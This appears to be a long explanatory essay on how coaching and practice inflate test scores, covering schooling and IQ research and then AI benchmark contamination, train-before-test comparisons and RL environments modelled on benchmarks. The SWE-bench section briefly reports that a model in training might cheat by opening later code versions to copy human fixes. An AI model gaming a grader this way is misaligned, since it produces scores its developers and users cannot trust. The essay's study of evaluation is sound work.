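The best evidence that practice can have wider effects comes from research on schooling. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates of the effect of schooling on intelligence test scores, from data on 615,812 people. More intelligent people tend to stay in education longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling would exaggerate the benefit. The studies used three methods to address this problem.

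| Method | Who the researchers compared | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| School-entry date | Children of nearly the same age who started school in different years | 5.2 IQ points |
| Change in the law | People who had to stay at school longer and people who did not | 2.1 IQ points |
| Earlier test score | People with similar scores when young but different amounts of education | 1.2 IQ points |

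Norway added two years of compulsory schooling in the 1960s, at different times in different places. Researchers estimated from military entrance tests that each extra year raised young men's scores by about 3.7 points.

Some of these gains may be inflation of the kind Koretz describes, since schools teach vocabulary and arithmetic, which intelligence tests also cover. In the school-entry studies, an extra year of school added 6.2 points on tests of school subjects such as reading and science. It added a smaller but still substantial 3.8 points on tests further from the lessons, which ranged from reasoning to speed of thinking. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, likewise found among 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 that schooling improved working memory and the ability to solve new problems, as well as acquired knowledge.

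The 1.2-point estimate is the least secure, and *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* challenges it as an estimate of what higher education adds. Any single test measures ability imperfectly, so people who went on to university may have been more able than their earlier scores suggested. In a comparison of people with equal early scores, a difference that already existed would then look like an effect of university.

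It is also unclear whether schooling raises *g*. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 people in Scotland. Most had taken an intelligence test at age 11, and all took ten varied tests at about 70. The researchers compared statistical models in which education raised scores through *g* with one in which it improved particular skills directly. The model with no effect on *g* fitted best, and it linked education to seven of the ten tests. The study covered only one group, and its members were not randomly assigned their years of schooling. If the result is right, schooling improves a wide range of skills without raising a single general ability, and those skills would still be of great value to people.

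School may have wider effects than brain training because it is more varied, or because there is much more of it. Owen's participants could meet the minimum with a total of three hours of practice, while a school year has roughly 1,000 hours of lessons. The studies can't separate these explanations.

### What carries over to AI models

The district's pupils did as well on the second version of Test B as on the first, and it was a different test that revealed the inflation in their scores. A benchmark's hidden questions resemble that second version, so audit-style evaluations of AI models also use a different test.

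The language models that lost most of their lead on MMLU when the answer options were removed closely resemble coached students. Reallocation is a weaker parallel. A teacher has a fixed number of hours, so spending more time on tested topics leaves less for the others, but a developer with enough money can add benchmark-like data and keep all the other training. A model's score may therefore be inflated without any loss of ability elsewhere.

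The size of coaching effects in people is a poor guide to their size in a model. A pupil who solves 20 practice problems on each of 180 school days completes 3,600 in a year. At that rate, a million problems would take nearly 280 years, but a developer can train a model on that many. So much practice might inflate a score far more than any teacher could. If the problems were varied enough, it might also have wider benefits, as schooling does. The evidence on *g* is also hard to apply to models, because *g* describes how test scores correlate across people, and the same abilities may not correlate in a model.

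Experiments on coaching are much easier with models than with pupils. Nobody can undo a pupil's coaching, and no two pupils are identical, so education researchers need large groups or a change in the law that allows a comparison. A developer can copy a model and train only one of the copies on benchmark-like data, an ablation that is still missing for o3. Repeating the experiment would show how much the results vary by chance. Testing a model also doesn't normally give it practice, because its weights stay fixed while it answers. But outsiders usually can't run this experiment on a commercial model, and a company may be as reluctant to have its scores audited as the school district that withdrew from the 1991 study.

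## Measuring how much of a score comes from preparation

Researchers cannot remove the effect of practice from a finished model, but they can compare its score with one that practice should have affected differently. The second score may come from new questions that imitate the old ones, from a copy of the model trained differently, or from a comparison in which every model has had the same practice. These checks detect different kinds of preparation, so a score can pass one and fail another.

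### Writing new questions to the same recipe

If a model has memorized a test's published questions, it should do worse on new questions that are otherwise the same. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested this on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark that OpenAI released in 2021. They commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems designed to match those in GSM8K. In one, Lee owns six shares that cost $40 each, and the solver must find the price at which Lee would make $24.

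The comparison works only if the copy is as hard as the original. People wrote all the new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one that took that many steps. Other people solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers threw out any problem on which the two answers differed. After further checks, 1,375 of the 2,108 new problems were left. The researchers dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because language models have more trouble with large numbers.

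Human annotators also helped check how closely GSM1k matches GSM8K. Nineteen annotators tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Another 14 solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

When the researchers tested models in the spring and summer of 2024, some scored as much as 8 percentage points lower on the copy than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the copy. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. For a model that solves about 80% of such problems, the difference between its scores on two tests of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could easily produce a drop of 2 points but is very unlikely to produce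 one of 8.

Even models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model over 25 times its size.

A little algebra shows what the gap between the two scores can reveal. Suppose a model can solve a share *p* of problems of this kind, and has also memorized the answers to a share *m* of the published test. It gets all the memorized questions right and a share *p* of the others, so:

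gap = [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *p*] − *p* = *m* × (1 − *p*)

If the model can solve 60% of such problems and has memorized a quarter of the test, it scores 70% on the original and 60% on the copy. But if it can solve 95%, the same amount of memorization adds only 1.25 points, too little to distinguish from chance in a test of this size. The best models of mid-2024 scored above 95% on GSM8K, so the lack of a drop on the copy doesn't show that they had never seen the original questions.

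Zhang and colleagues also suspected that strong models could have seen GSM8K in training without needing to rely on memory. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of a drop, and they thought it unlikely that the company had kept GSM8K out of the training data for its largest model alone.

The formula has no term for practice on similar problems because practice changes *p* itself. If a developer trains a model on half a million school mathematics problems and the model's success rate rises from 50% to 80%, its scores on GSM8K and GSM1k will both rise by 30 points. The gap between the two scores will be zero before and after, so neither a secret copy of a test nor the comparison of o3's public and semi-private scores can measure the benefit of practice.

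A gap also doesn't always mean that a model has memorized the test. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test questions, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text from their training data. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, but there were exceptions. Math-Shepherd, a version of a Mistral model, had one of the largest gaps but assigned the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned them high probabilities and had hardly any gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training text. The researchers suggest that some developers may have caused a gap without leaking any questions, by collecting training data very similar to the benchmark or by choosing whichever version of a model scored best on it.

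A drop could also mean that the copy is harder in some way its makers didn't notice. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes checking this with a simple program that uses only surface features to identify whether a question comes from the original or the copy. If the program can't do this, the two sets match well on those features. Otherwise, the features it relied on show where the sets differ.

### Fresh questions for newer models

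GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest, because school arithmetic is too easy for the leading models. *VeRA* (2026), a more recent study, compared 16 models' scores on four benchmarks with their scores on fresh versions of the same questions, which require the same calculations with different inputs. The only clear drops were on problems from two years of AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition whose questions are widely available. Scores did not clearly drop on the control, another hard benchmark that far fewer people use.

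The formula predicts this. Memorization produces a visible gap only if models have seen the questions and would otherwise get many of them wrong. The control also makes it less likely that the new numbers made the problems harder.

Changing a problem's inputs makes it easier to keep the difficulty constant, but it is a narrower test than writing new problems, because a model that has memorized the method for one AIME problem can apply it to new numbers. Zhang and colleagues had similarly favoured human-written questions because numerical variations cover only a tiny part of the possible problems.

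Some researchers look for memorized questions more directly. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to guess a missing answer option in a multiple-choice question. Someone who knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra can't know which wrong answers the question's author listed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed the missing options much less often on newly generated questions than on three existing benchmarks. This suggests that all three models had memorized some of the older material, although some options follow a pattern, so a model could guess them without having memorized them.

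*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found stronger evidence in base models, which have only been pretrained. Across 20 benchmarks, some base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for these questions, some scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

Giving no credit for leaked questions can understate a model's ability, because it might have solved some of them anyway. Suppose 20 of 100 questions have leaked, and a model gets all 20 right along with 56 of the other 80. Its score is 76%, or 56% without credit for the leaked questions. It solved 70% of the questions that hadn't leaked, which is a better estimate of its ability if the leaked questions were about as hard as the rest.

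### Training one copy on the test questions

A researcher who can train a model can find out directly what seeing the test questions is worth. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, made two copies of the same model. They trained one on a benchmark's training split and the other on the test questions themselves, then gave both the test. The copy that trained on the test should have a large advantage if memorizing particular questions helps. They call its relative advantage the Oracle Performance Gap:

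gap = (score after training on the test − score after training on the training split) / score after training on the test

For example, if the two copies scored 80% and 60%, the gap would be 25%.

The main experiments used two small open models, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, with about 3 and 7 billion weights. The benchmarks were GSM8K; MATH, a harder set of competition problems; DeepScaler, a large mixed collection of mathematics problems; and HeadQA, which comes from Spanish medical exams. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model tried each problem five times and an automatic grader checked the final answers. The table shows the 7B model's results. All scores are percentages on the test questions.

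| Benchmark | No extra training | Trained on the training split | Trained on the test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53% |

The gap almost vanished, including for the 3B model, where it ranged from −0.77% to 1.07%. The researchers got similar results with another reinforcement learning method, with Llama 3 8B, and with three more benchmarks of medical, logical and general questions.

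Fine-tuning on worked solutions produced much larger gaps, from about 5% on GSM8K to 36% on DeepScaler. But the fine-tuning also damaged the models, so this is not a clean contrast between a method that memorizes and one that doesn't. The 7B model solved 68.8% of the MATH test before fine-tuning, 42.0% after fine-tuning on worked solutions from the training split, and only 64.2% after fine-tuning on the test itself. A recipe that lowers a model's score by 27 points is a poor guide to what competent fine-tuning would do. The HeadQA results are also odd, because for both model sizes the published score after fine-tuning on the test is identical, to two decimal places, to the score without extra training. One set of figures may be a copying mistake.

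### What a vanishing gap means

Chen and colleagues conclude from the reinforcement learning results that keeping test questions out of the training data is no longer enough to show that a model can generalize. But you would also expect a gap near zero if the training had worked well. The copy trained on the training split did just as well on new questions as a copy that had practised on them, so what it learned applied to the whole benchmark. This supports the narrow claim that the model can answer more questions of the same kind.

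The gap could also be small because reinforcement learning on the test barely teaches a model the answers to particular questions. In that case, the gap would be small however similar or different the training and test questions are. The model sees only whether its own attempts were right, not the correct answers, so if all five attempts at a problem fail, it has no success to learn from. The copy trained on the MATH test still failed 26% of those problems, and the one trained on the DeepScaler test failed 57%.

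The models could also have seen the questions during pretraining, which would give both copies the same initial advantage. The researchers dismiss this because further training raised the scores, but a model that has already seen a test can still improve on it. Similar results on several benchmarks and with a different model family make earlier exposure less likely to explain the whole pattern, though they don't rule it out.

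Preparation can contribute to a score even when the gap disappears. Compared with no extra training, practice on the training split added 3.3 points on GSM8K, 5.2 on MATH, 6.7 on DeepScaler and 23 on HeadQA.

Much of the HeadQA gain probably comes from learning the format. Training on a tenth of the training split produced almost 21 of the 23 points gained. Without extra training, the 7B model also did slightly worse than the 3B one, which suggests that it was losing marks for something other than a lack of medical knowledge.

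### Changing the difficulty, subject or rules

Chen and colleagues next tested whether the training helped on questions less like the practice material. They first divided MATH into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate copy on each. The 7B copies had similar average scores, from 78.6% to 80.1%. But on the hardest problems, the copy trained on the hardest level scored 64%, compared with 52% for the copy trained on the easiest.

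That comparison favours the first copy, because the researchers tested it on problems it had trained on. In a separate experiment with held-out problems, its counterpart solved 52.5% of the hardest level, and a model with no extra training solved 50%. For the 3B model, by contrast, training on the hardest level raised the score on held-out hard problems from 22.5% to 47.5%, and training on the easiest level raised it to 32.5%. These scores are consistent with only about 40 problems per level, which would be too few to settle how much better it is to practise on hard problems. But the experiment does show that a single average can hide differences that matter to someone with hard problems to solve.

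The next test varied the subject matter. The researchers mapped 44,785 problems with a program that places texts with similar meanings close together. They trained a copy of the model on 2,000 problems from one small region of the map, then tested it on five groups of 80 problems at increasing distances from that region.

| Distance from the training problems | Gain of the 3B model | Gain of the 7B model |
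|---|---|---|
| Closest | +2.25 points | +7.25 points |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest | −3.75 | −2.50 |

The steady decline in both models is good evidence that the benefit of practice faded with distance. The losses in the last row are much less certain. On a test of 80 problems, 2.5 points is only two problems. If the trained and untrained models got different results on ten of the 80, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points. These numbers are too weak to support the researchers' claim that the training harmed performance on distant problems.

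Finally, they rewrote problems so that an ordinary rule no longer applied. One problem required addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. With *x* = 0, the expression (3*x* − 2)/(*x* − 2) then equals 3, because the top becomes 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the bottom is −2. The model followed the usual order and answered 1. The trained 7B model's score fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on these counterfactual ones, and the 3B model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

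Three doctoral students checked 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 95% of them solvable, so faulty questions can't explain most of the drop. But the researchers didn't report how the models did on these problems before the reinforcement learning, and the models may have been just as bad or worse at following strange rules then. The results show a weakness that the ordinary MATH score doesn't reveal, but practising for MATH may not have caused it.

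### Giving every model the same practice

People often want to compare models rather than measure how much preparation any one of them had. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest giving every model the same large amount of training on benchmark-like data before the test, which should make earlier differences in preparation matter much less.

Unequal practice can reverse a ranking. Suppose that, with unlimited practice, model A would score 80% on a benchmark and model B would score 86%. With no practice, either model would score 24 points lower because the questions are unfamiliar, and every 10,000 practice examples halve that loss. A's developer has used 30,000 such examples, and B's developer has used none.

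| Extra practice for each model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 62.0% |
| 10,000 examples | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| 20,000 examples | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| 40,000 examples | 79.8% | 84.5% |

A starts 15 points ahead and finishes almost 5 points behind. The amount of extra practice matters because if the organizers had stopped at 10,000 examples, A would still have been ahead due to its earlier training, even though both models had practiced equally.

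Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used much more than that. Before testing 56 base models on MMLU, they fine-tuned each on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. To compare newer and older models fairly, they also had to allow for the computation that went into pretraining, and they did so with this equation:

*A* = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*

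Here *A* is a model's accuracy and *C* is its pretraining computation. The model is expected to score at the guessing rate *r* until log *C* passes a threshold *c*, and then to improve at the rate *α*. *N* is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at the same computation. *ε* is random variation.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before equal practice | After equal practice |
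|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

Neither of the remaining leads was statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the practice, as you would expect if the newer ones had already done plenty of it.

To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned copies of older models on the same kinds of data, which put the copies 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points ahead on GSM8K. After they gave the originals and the copies the same additional practice, both leads shrank to 0.6 points. The method can therefore remove nearly all of an advantage known to come from practice.

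Training the older models on the same kind of data can't show that the newer models' advantage was worthless. If the newer models had learned to solve school mathematics problems, giving the older models 600,000 mathematics problems might teach them the same thing, and the lead would disappear even though the newer models' skill was real. For MMLU, the experiment without answer options is separate evidence that the lead came mainly from skill at multiple choice, but there is no similar evidence for GSM8K.

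### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Equal practice also changes how suddenly models seem to acquire an ability. Researchers call an ability emergent if small models do no better than guessing and larger ones improve sharply. On MMLU, the older models began to beat guessing at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining. After they trained on 64,000 practice questions, they began to beat it at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, or 23 times fewer. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation also fitted the results better, accounting for 95% of the variation instead of 63%.

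So some of the smaller models had failed for lack of practice, and a modest amount was enough to bring out or teach the ability. Other researchers have argued that sudden jumps in performance come from how benchmarks count correct answers. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still saw a sharp improvement on MMLU when they used a scoring rule that gives credit for the probability a model assigns to each option, so the choice of scoring rule doesn't fully explain the jump.

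Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) independently found the same shift in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned versions of OpenLLaMA saved at different points in its pretraining, using varying amounts of practice data. More practice moved the threshold to weaker models. By estimating the threshold with almost no practice, they could in some cases predict when an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. A weak model's failure on an unfamiliar test can therefore be a poor predictor of how slightly stronger models will do.

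### Do the rankings agree?

If equal practice removes a distortion, it should make model rankings from different benchmarks more similar. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's own training data, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They compared the resulting rankings with those from the usual method, which they call direct evaluation.

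The study measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*, which compares how two benchmarks order every possible pair of models. Without ties, *τ* is the share of pairs on which the benchmarks agree minus the share on which they disagree, so it is 1 for identical rankings and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76 with equal practice. For 61 models, which form 1,830 pairs, the number of pairs on which two typical benchmarks disagreed fell from roughly 440 to 220. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

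Natural Questions Open, which asks factual questions without answer options, changed most noticeably. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Under direct evaluation, Qwen1.5-14B ranked 50th on it, below the 774-million-weight version of the much older GPT-2, which ranked 45th. After equal practice, Qwen ranked 14th and GPT-2 ranked 55th. The first ranking is very unlikely to have reflected what the two models could do with a little preparation.

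The researchers also asked how well a single number for each model could summarize all its scores. This number accounted for 70% of the variation under direct evaluation and 86% after equal practice. It resembles the general factor in human intelligence tests, but it also tends to rise with pretraining compute. Rankings could therefore agree mainly because larger models learn most things better, rather than because every benchmark measures the ability it is named after.

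Fine-tuning might have made the rankings agree artificially, for instance by overwriting real differences between the models. To check, the researchers measured how well each model, before any fine-tuning, predicted text from 2025, which was too recent to be in their training data. For base models, the ranking on this test agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average *τ* of 0.78. This suggests that the rankings after equal practice reflect differences the models already had. The evidence is weaker for models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions, where the average *τ* was 0.51.

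The choice of benchmarks may have slightly increased the agreement. The researchers left out six, partly because fine-tuning on them gave strange results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Most of the remaining 24 were multiple-choice tests, and no model had more than 14 billion weights, so the same agreement may not appear among today's largest models on long software tasks.

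### Potential and present ability

Equal practice measures how well a model could do after further training, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. Someone who plans to use a model without further training needs to know its present ability. In the invented example, B has more potential, but it currently scores 62% while A scores 77%. The researchers accept this and recommend publishing both results.

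Potential also depends on how much practice people can provide. Each benchmark in the study had at least 1,000 training examples, and the researchers used up to 50,000. An insurer with 40 past cases may fall far short of the study's result, and a different model might learn more from so few. The method only partly follows Chollet's idea of comparing systems by how efficiently they learn. It gives them equal new experience but doesn't account for what each already knew or how quickly it improved.

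Even so, equal practice could discourage developers from neglecting other work to prepare for a benchmark. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, models benchmarking as a game in which developers decide how much to spend on raising their scores. It proves that current benchmarks have no stable outcome in this game, because some developer can always gain by changing its spending. If the organizers first give every model the same practice, the game has exactly one stable outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality. The proof requires what the paper calls mild conditions, and a real company may have other reasons to want a high score before equal practice, such as publicity.

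The largest obstacle is that outsiders often can't fine-tune a commercial model, and many newer benchmarks don't come with training data. Zhang and colleagues reply that companies should make their models easier to fine-tune, and that benchmark makers should publish practice material. Those steps would help with future comparisons, but not with judging a model that is closed today.

The method would have suited the dispute over o3. OpenAI could have fine-tuned o1 on the same 300 ARC puzzles and tested it again. If o1's score had risen from 32% to 70%, most of o3's lead would have come from practice that o1 had lacked. If the score had stayed near 32%, the critics would have needed another explanation. ARC Prize had the hidden puzzles, but only OpenAI had enough access to o1 to run the comparison.

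## Reinforcement learning on tasks built to resemble benchmarks

Researchers can give every model the same practice when that practice is a fixed set of exam questions. But much of the preparation for today's benchmarks happens in reinforcement learning (RL) environments, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Companies keep most of their environments private, so outsiders can't inspect or repeat this practice.

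### How a fixed bug becomes a training task

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that programmers solved in 12 open-source projects. One comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django's username check accepted names that ended with an invisible line break, and the programmers fixed this by changing the end-of-text symbol in two patterns.

To turn such a bug into a task, a builder restores the project's code to just before the fix and puts it in a container, an isolated software environment where the model can run commands and edit files. The prompt is the original bug report with some instructions.

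The grader runs tests, which are short programs that check what the code does. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem has two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. For the username problem, a test in this set could submit a name ending in a line break and check that Django rejects it. The second set passes both before and after a correct fix, so it catches a repair that breaks something else. The model sees neither set and solves the problem only if every test passes.

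The builder also has to hide the answer from the model. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI runs the benchmark without network access and deletes the part of the project's history that follows the bug report, because it contains the human repair. A researcher told Barber and Denain that a model in training might cheat in the same way, by opening later versions of the code. If the grader rewards this, the model gets better at finding other people's repairs rather than writing its own.

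In a common training method called GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, and the software compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts to fix the username bug pass, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failed ones less likely.

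If all 16 attempts at a task fail, or all pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore look for tasks the model already solves occasionally. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a success rate of at least 2 or 3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including at least one success.

To make training tasks that resemble SWE-bench Verified, a developer only has to choose bugs outside the benchmark's 500. The kind of prompt, the container and the scoring method can stay the same.

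### The market for environments

AI developers build some environments themselves and buy others from specialized startups and from companies such as Surge and Mercor, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

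A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A good replica of a complex product such as the workplace chat program Slack can cost about $300,000. The startup Mechanize estimates that developers also spend about $2,400 on computation for each task in training, so a cheap but faulty task can waste more money than it cost to buy.

Some of these environments openly imitate benchmarks. The company Prime Intellect offers bounties for new environments, including ones based on prominent benchmarks. One interviewee thought the best people to build environments were probably those who had created benchmarks that people actually use.

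But developers also have customers to satisfy. Interviewees saw fast growth in office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder said coding environments were moving beyond tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified towards simulating a programmer's whole working day, with a bug tracker and a code editor. The interviews don't show how many tasks developers choose because they expect a higher benchmark score, and the same task can both raise scores and serve customers.

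### The critics' case

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed the problem with Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). He was puzzled that models did so well on hard evaluations yet made elementary mistakes in use. For example, a model might introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

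One of Sutskever's explanations was that developers choose RL tasks with evaluations in mind. In pretraining, they can use nearly all the text they have, but in reinforcement learning they have to decide which tasks to create. A team that wants good results on release day will ask what training would help. Sutskever thought developers did this inadvertently.

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thought models were like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate variations of them.

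The two students in the example differ in talent as well as practice. Doing well after 100 hours is a sign of unusual ability, which Sutskever said the second student had from the start. The first student's additional 9,900 hours make that student's contest results weaker evidence of how well they will do at other work, but it doesn't follow that the extra practice made them a worse programmer.

Sutskever's explanation also depends on models generalizing poorly. If they generalized well, training on tasks inspired by a coding test would produce better programmers. Patel suggested that developers could address this either by adding many more kinds of environment or by finding a way of training that lets a model learn more from each one.

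A month later, Andrej Karpathy (2025) wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that he had lost trust in benchmarks. He pointed out that a benchmark with automatic scoring is almost an RL environment already. He called training on the test set "a new art form" and wrote that teams at AI companies inevitably build environments close to the benchmarks, and their models become very good at those kinds of task while remaining weak elsewhere.

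Both men know the industry well, but neither offered measurements. Sutskever was partly reporting what he had heard about other companies. Their accounts make it plausible that developers train for evaluations, but can't establish how much of any particular score comes from that training.

### What else a model might learn

Karpathy's review also contains much of the argument that this training builds general skill. He credited reinforcement learning with most of the progress in AI capabilities during 2025. He wrote that models that practised on mathematics and code learned to break problems into steps and to go back when an approach failed. Those strategies could also be useful for very different tasks.

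A model that practises repairing software might learn to reproduce a fault before changing anything, then to check afterwards that the fault has gone. The same habits would help it reconcile two sets of accounts, but learning only where Django keeps its username patterns would not.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* describes an attempt to teach such habits. Its system, TerminalHorizon, generates long tasks from 25 professional fields, from payroll to radio astronomy, for agents that use a computer's command line. The researchers had a stronger model attempt the tasks, then fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-27B on 2,852 records of those attempts.

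The original and fine-tuned models each had 12 hours for some research problems. One problem was to combine noisy 3D scans of a scene, taken from different viewpoints. The original model measured its work by how closely the result matched a single view, scored well on that measure and stopped after 12 minutes. The fine-tuned model noticed that a similar measure of its own might reward copying one view. It held back one view at a time to check whether the others could reconstruct it, found gaps and changed its method. The fine-tuned model scored 78 out of 100 on the official hidden evaluation, compared with 48 for the original.

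This is the sort of checking that Sutskever found missing, although the researchers reported only a few such cases.

### What decontamination removes

To check for contamination, the TerminalHorizon researchers first looked for any run of 13 consecutive words that appeared in both a training task and a benchmark question, and found none. To find less exact copies, they broke each description into overlapping runs of five words and calculated:

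similarity = number of runs in both descriptions / number of different runs in either

The most similar pair of descriptions scored 0.006, on a scale where identical descriptions would score 1. The researchers also used other measures, such as shared vocabulary, and had a language model read the 190 most suspicious pairs in full. It judged none to be copies or close paraphrases.

Under the reviewing model's instructions, shared tools, subject knowledge or ways of working did not by themselves count as contamination. If the username bug is in the test, a training task that changes only the project's name should fail the contamination check. A task about a date field that accepts impossible dates should pass, even though it also requires the model to find and fix faulty validation of user input and satisfy hidden tests.

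A stricter rule would exclude much ordinary programming. But a clean result from this check supports only the narrow claim. TerminalHorizon tasks have the same basic parts as those in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and the stronger model worked on them through the same harness the researchers used for their Terminal-Bench tests. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 46.8% to 60.7%. Judging whether it learned anything more general requires tests that have less in common with the training.

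### A simulated computer shop

*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearer experiments. Surge AI, where the researchers work, built the environment, called Corecraft. It simulates the customer support department of an online computer parts shop, with more than 2,500 records, such as orders and warranty policies, and 23 tools for using them. A typical task might ask whether the parts in an order are compatible, which one to replace and what the new total would be.

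The researchers trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion weights, on 1,000 tasks and kept 150 for testing. It attempted each training task 16 times. Another language model marked the answers against a checklist written by experts, and the reward was the share of items satisfied. GLM 4.6 passed a test task only if its answer satisfied every item.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Corecraft, held-out tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
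| τ²-Bench Retail, customer service in another shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| BFCL Parallel, several software commands at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL Simple, single software commands | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks with 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The first row supports only the narrow claim, because the held-out tasks come from the same simulated shop. τ²-Bench Retail tests near transfer. Toolathlon is better evidence of wider skill, since its tasks include grading students' assignments and managing servers. The researchers ran all 108 Toolathlon tasks three times. After training, the model solved 19 tasks every time, up from 10, and 38 at least once, up from 32. Much of the gain therefore came from more reliably solving tasks that the original model could sometimes solve.

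Mehta and colleagues credit the realism, variety and quality of their environment, but they didn't compare it with a simpler one, so any practice with tools might have helped as much. They also trained only one model, and their company sells environments, so it has an interest in showing that they work. Even so, the results count against the most pessimistic reading of Sutskever's argument, which is that such training teaches a model nothing beyond its own tasks.

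### Learning from another model's attempts

In *Skill2Env*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated 2,963 tasks from public instruction files for AI agents, designing them around general demands such as planning and recovering from errors. As in TerminalHorizon, they used fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on about 1,500 of a stronger model's best attempts at the tasks. Qwen's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 36.6 to 45.0.

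The two projects have three benchmarks in common.

| Benchmark | *Skill2Env*, before and after | TerminalHorizon, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 44.9 → 58.4 | 46.8 → 60.7 |
| AutomationBench, office work across applications | 10.3 → 17.7 | 5.5 → 17.2 |
| VitaBench, services such as travel bookings | 38.9 → 44.8 | 20.5 → 31.8 |

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has only 89 tasks, so either project's gain there could be partly due to luck. But *Skill2Env* repeated the comparison with four harnesses and found gains of 11 to 17 points, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. The result also suggests that the model hadn't merely learned to use one harness.

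It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the environments. The stronger model averaged 54.4 on the seven benchmarks, and the model trained on its attempts closed nearly half the gap between them. Some of that gain may have come from imitating a better model, and training on attempts at quite different tasks might have helped as much.

One part of the experiment separates the effect of the tasks from that of the teacher by changing the tasks while keeping the same teacher and number of examples. The researchers made the tasks harder in two rounds, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on 500 successful attempts from each stage. The average score rose slightly, from 40.6 with the original tasks to 42.5 after one round and 42.9 after two.

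### Does practice in mathematics help elsewhere?

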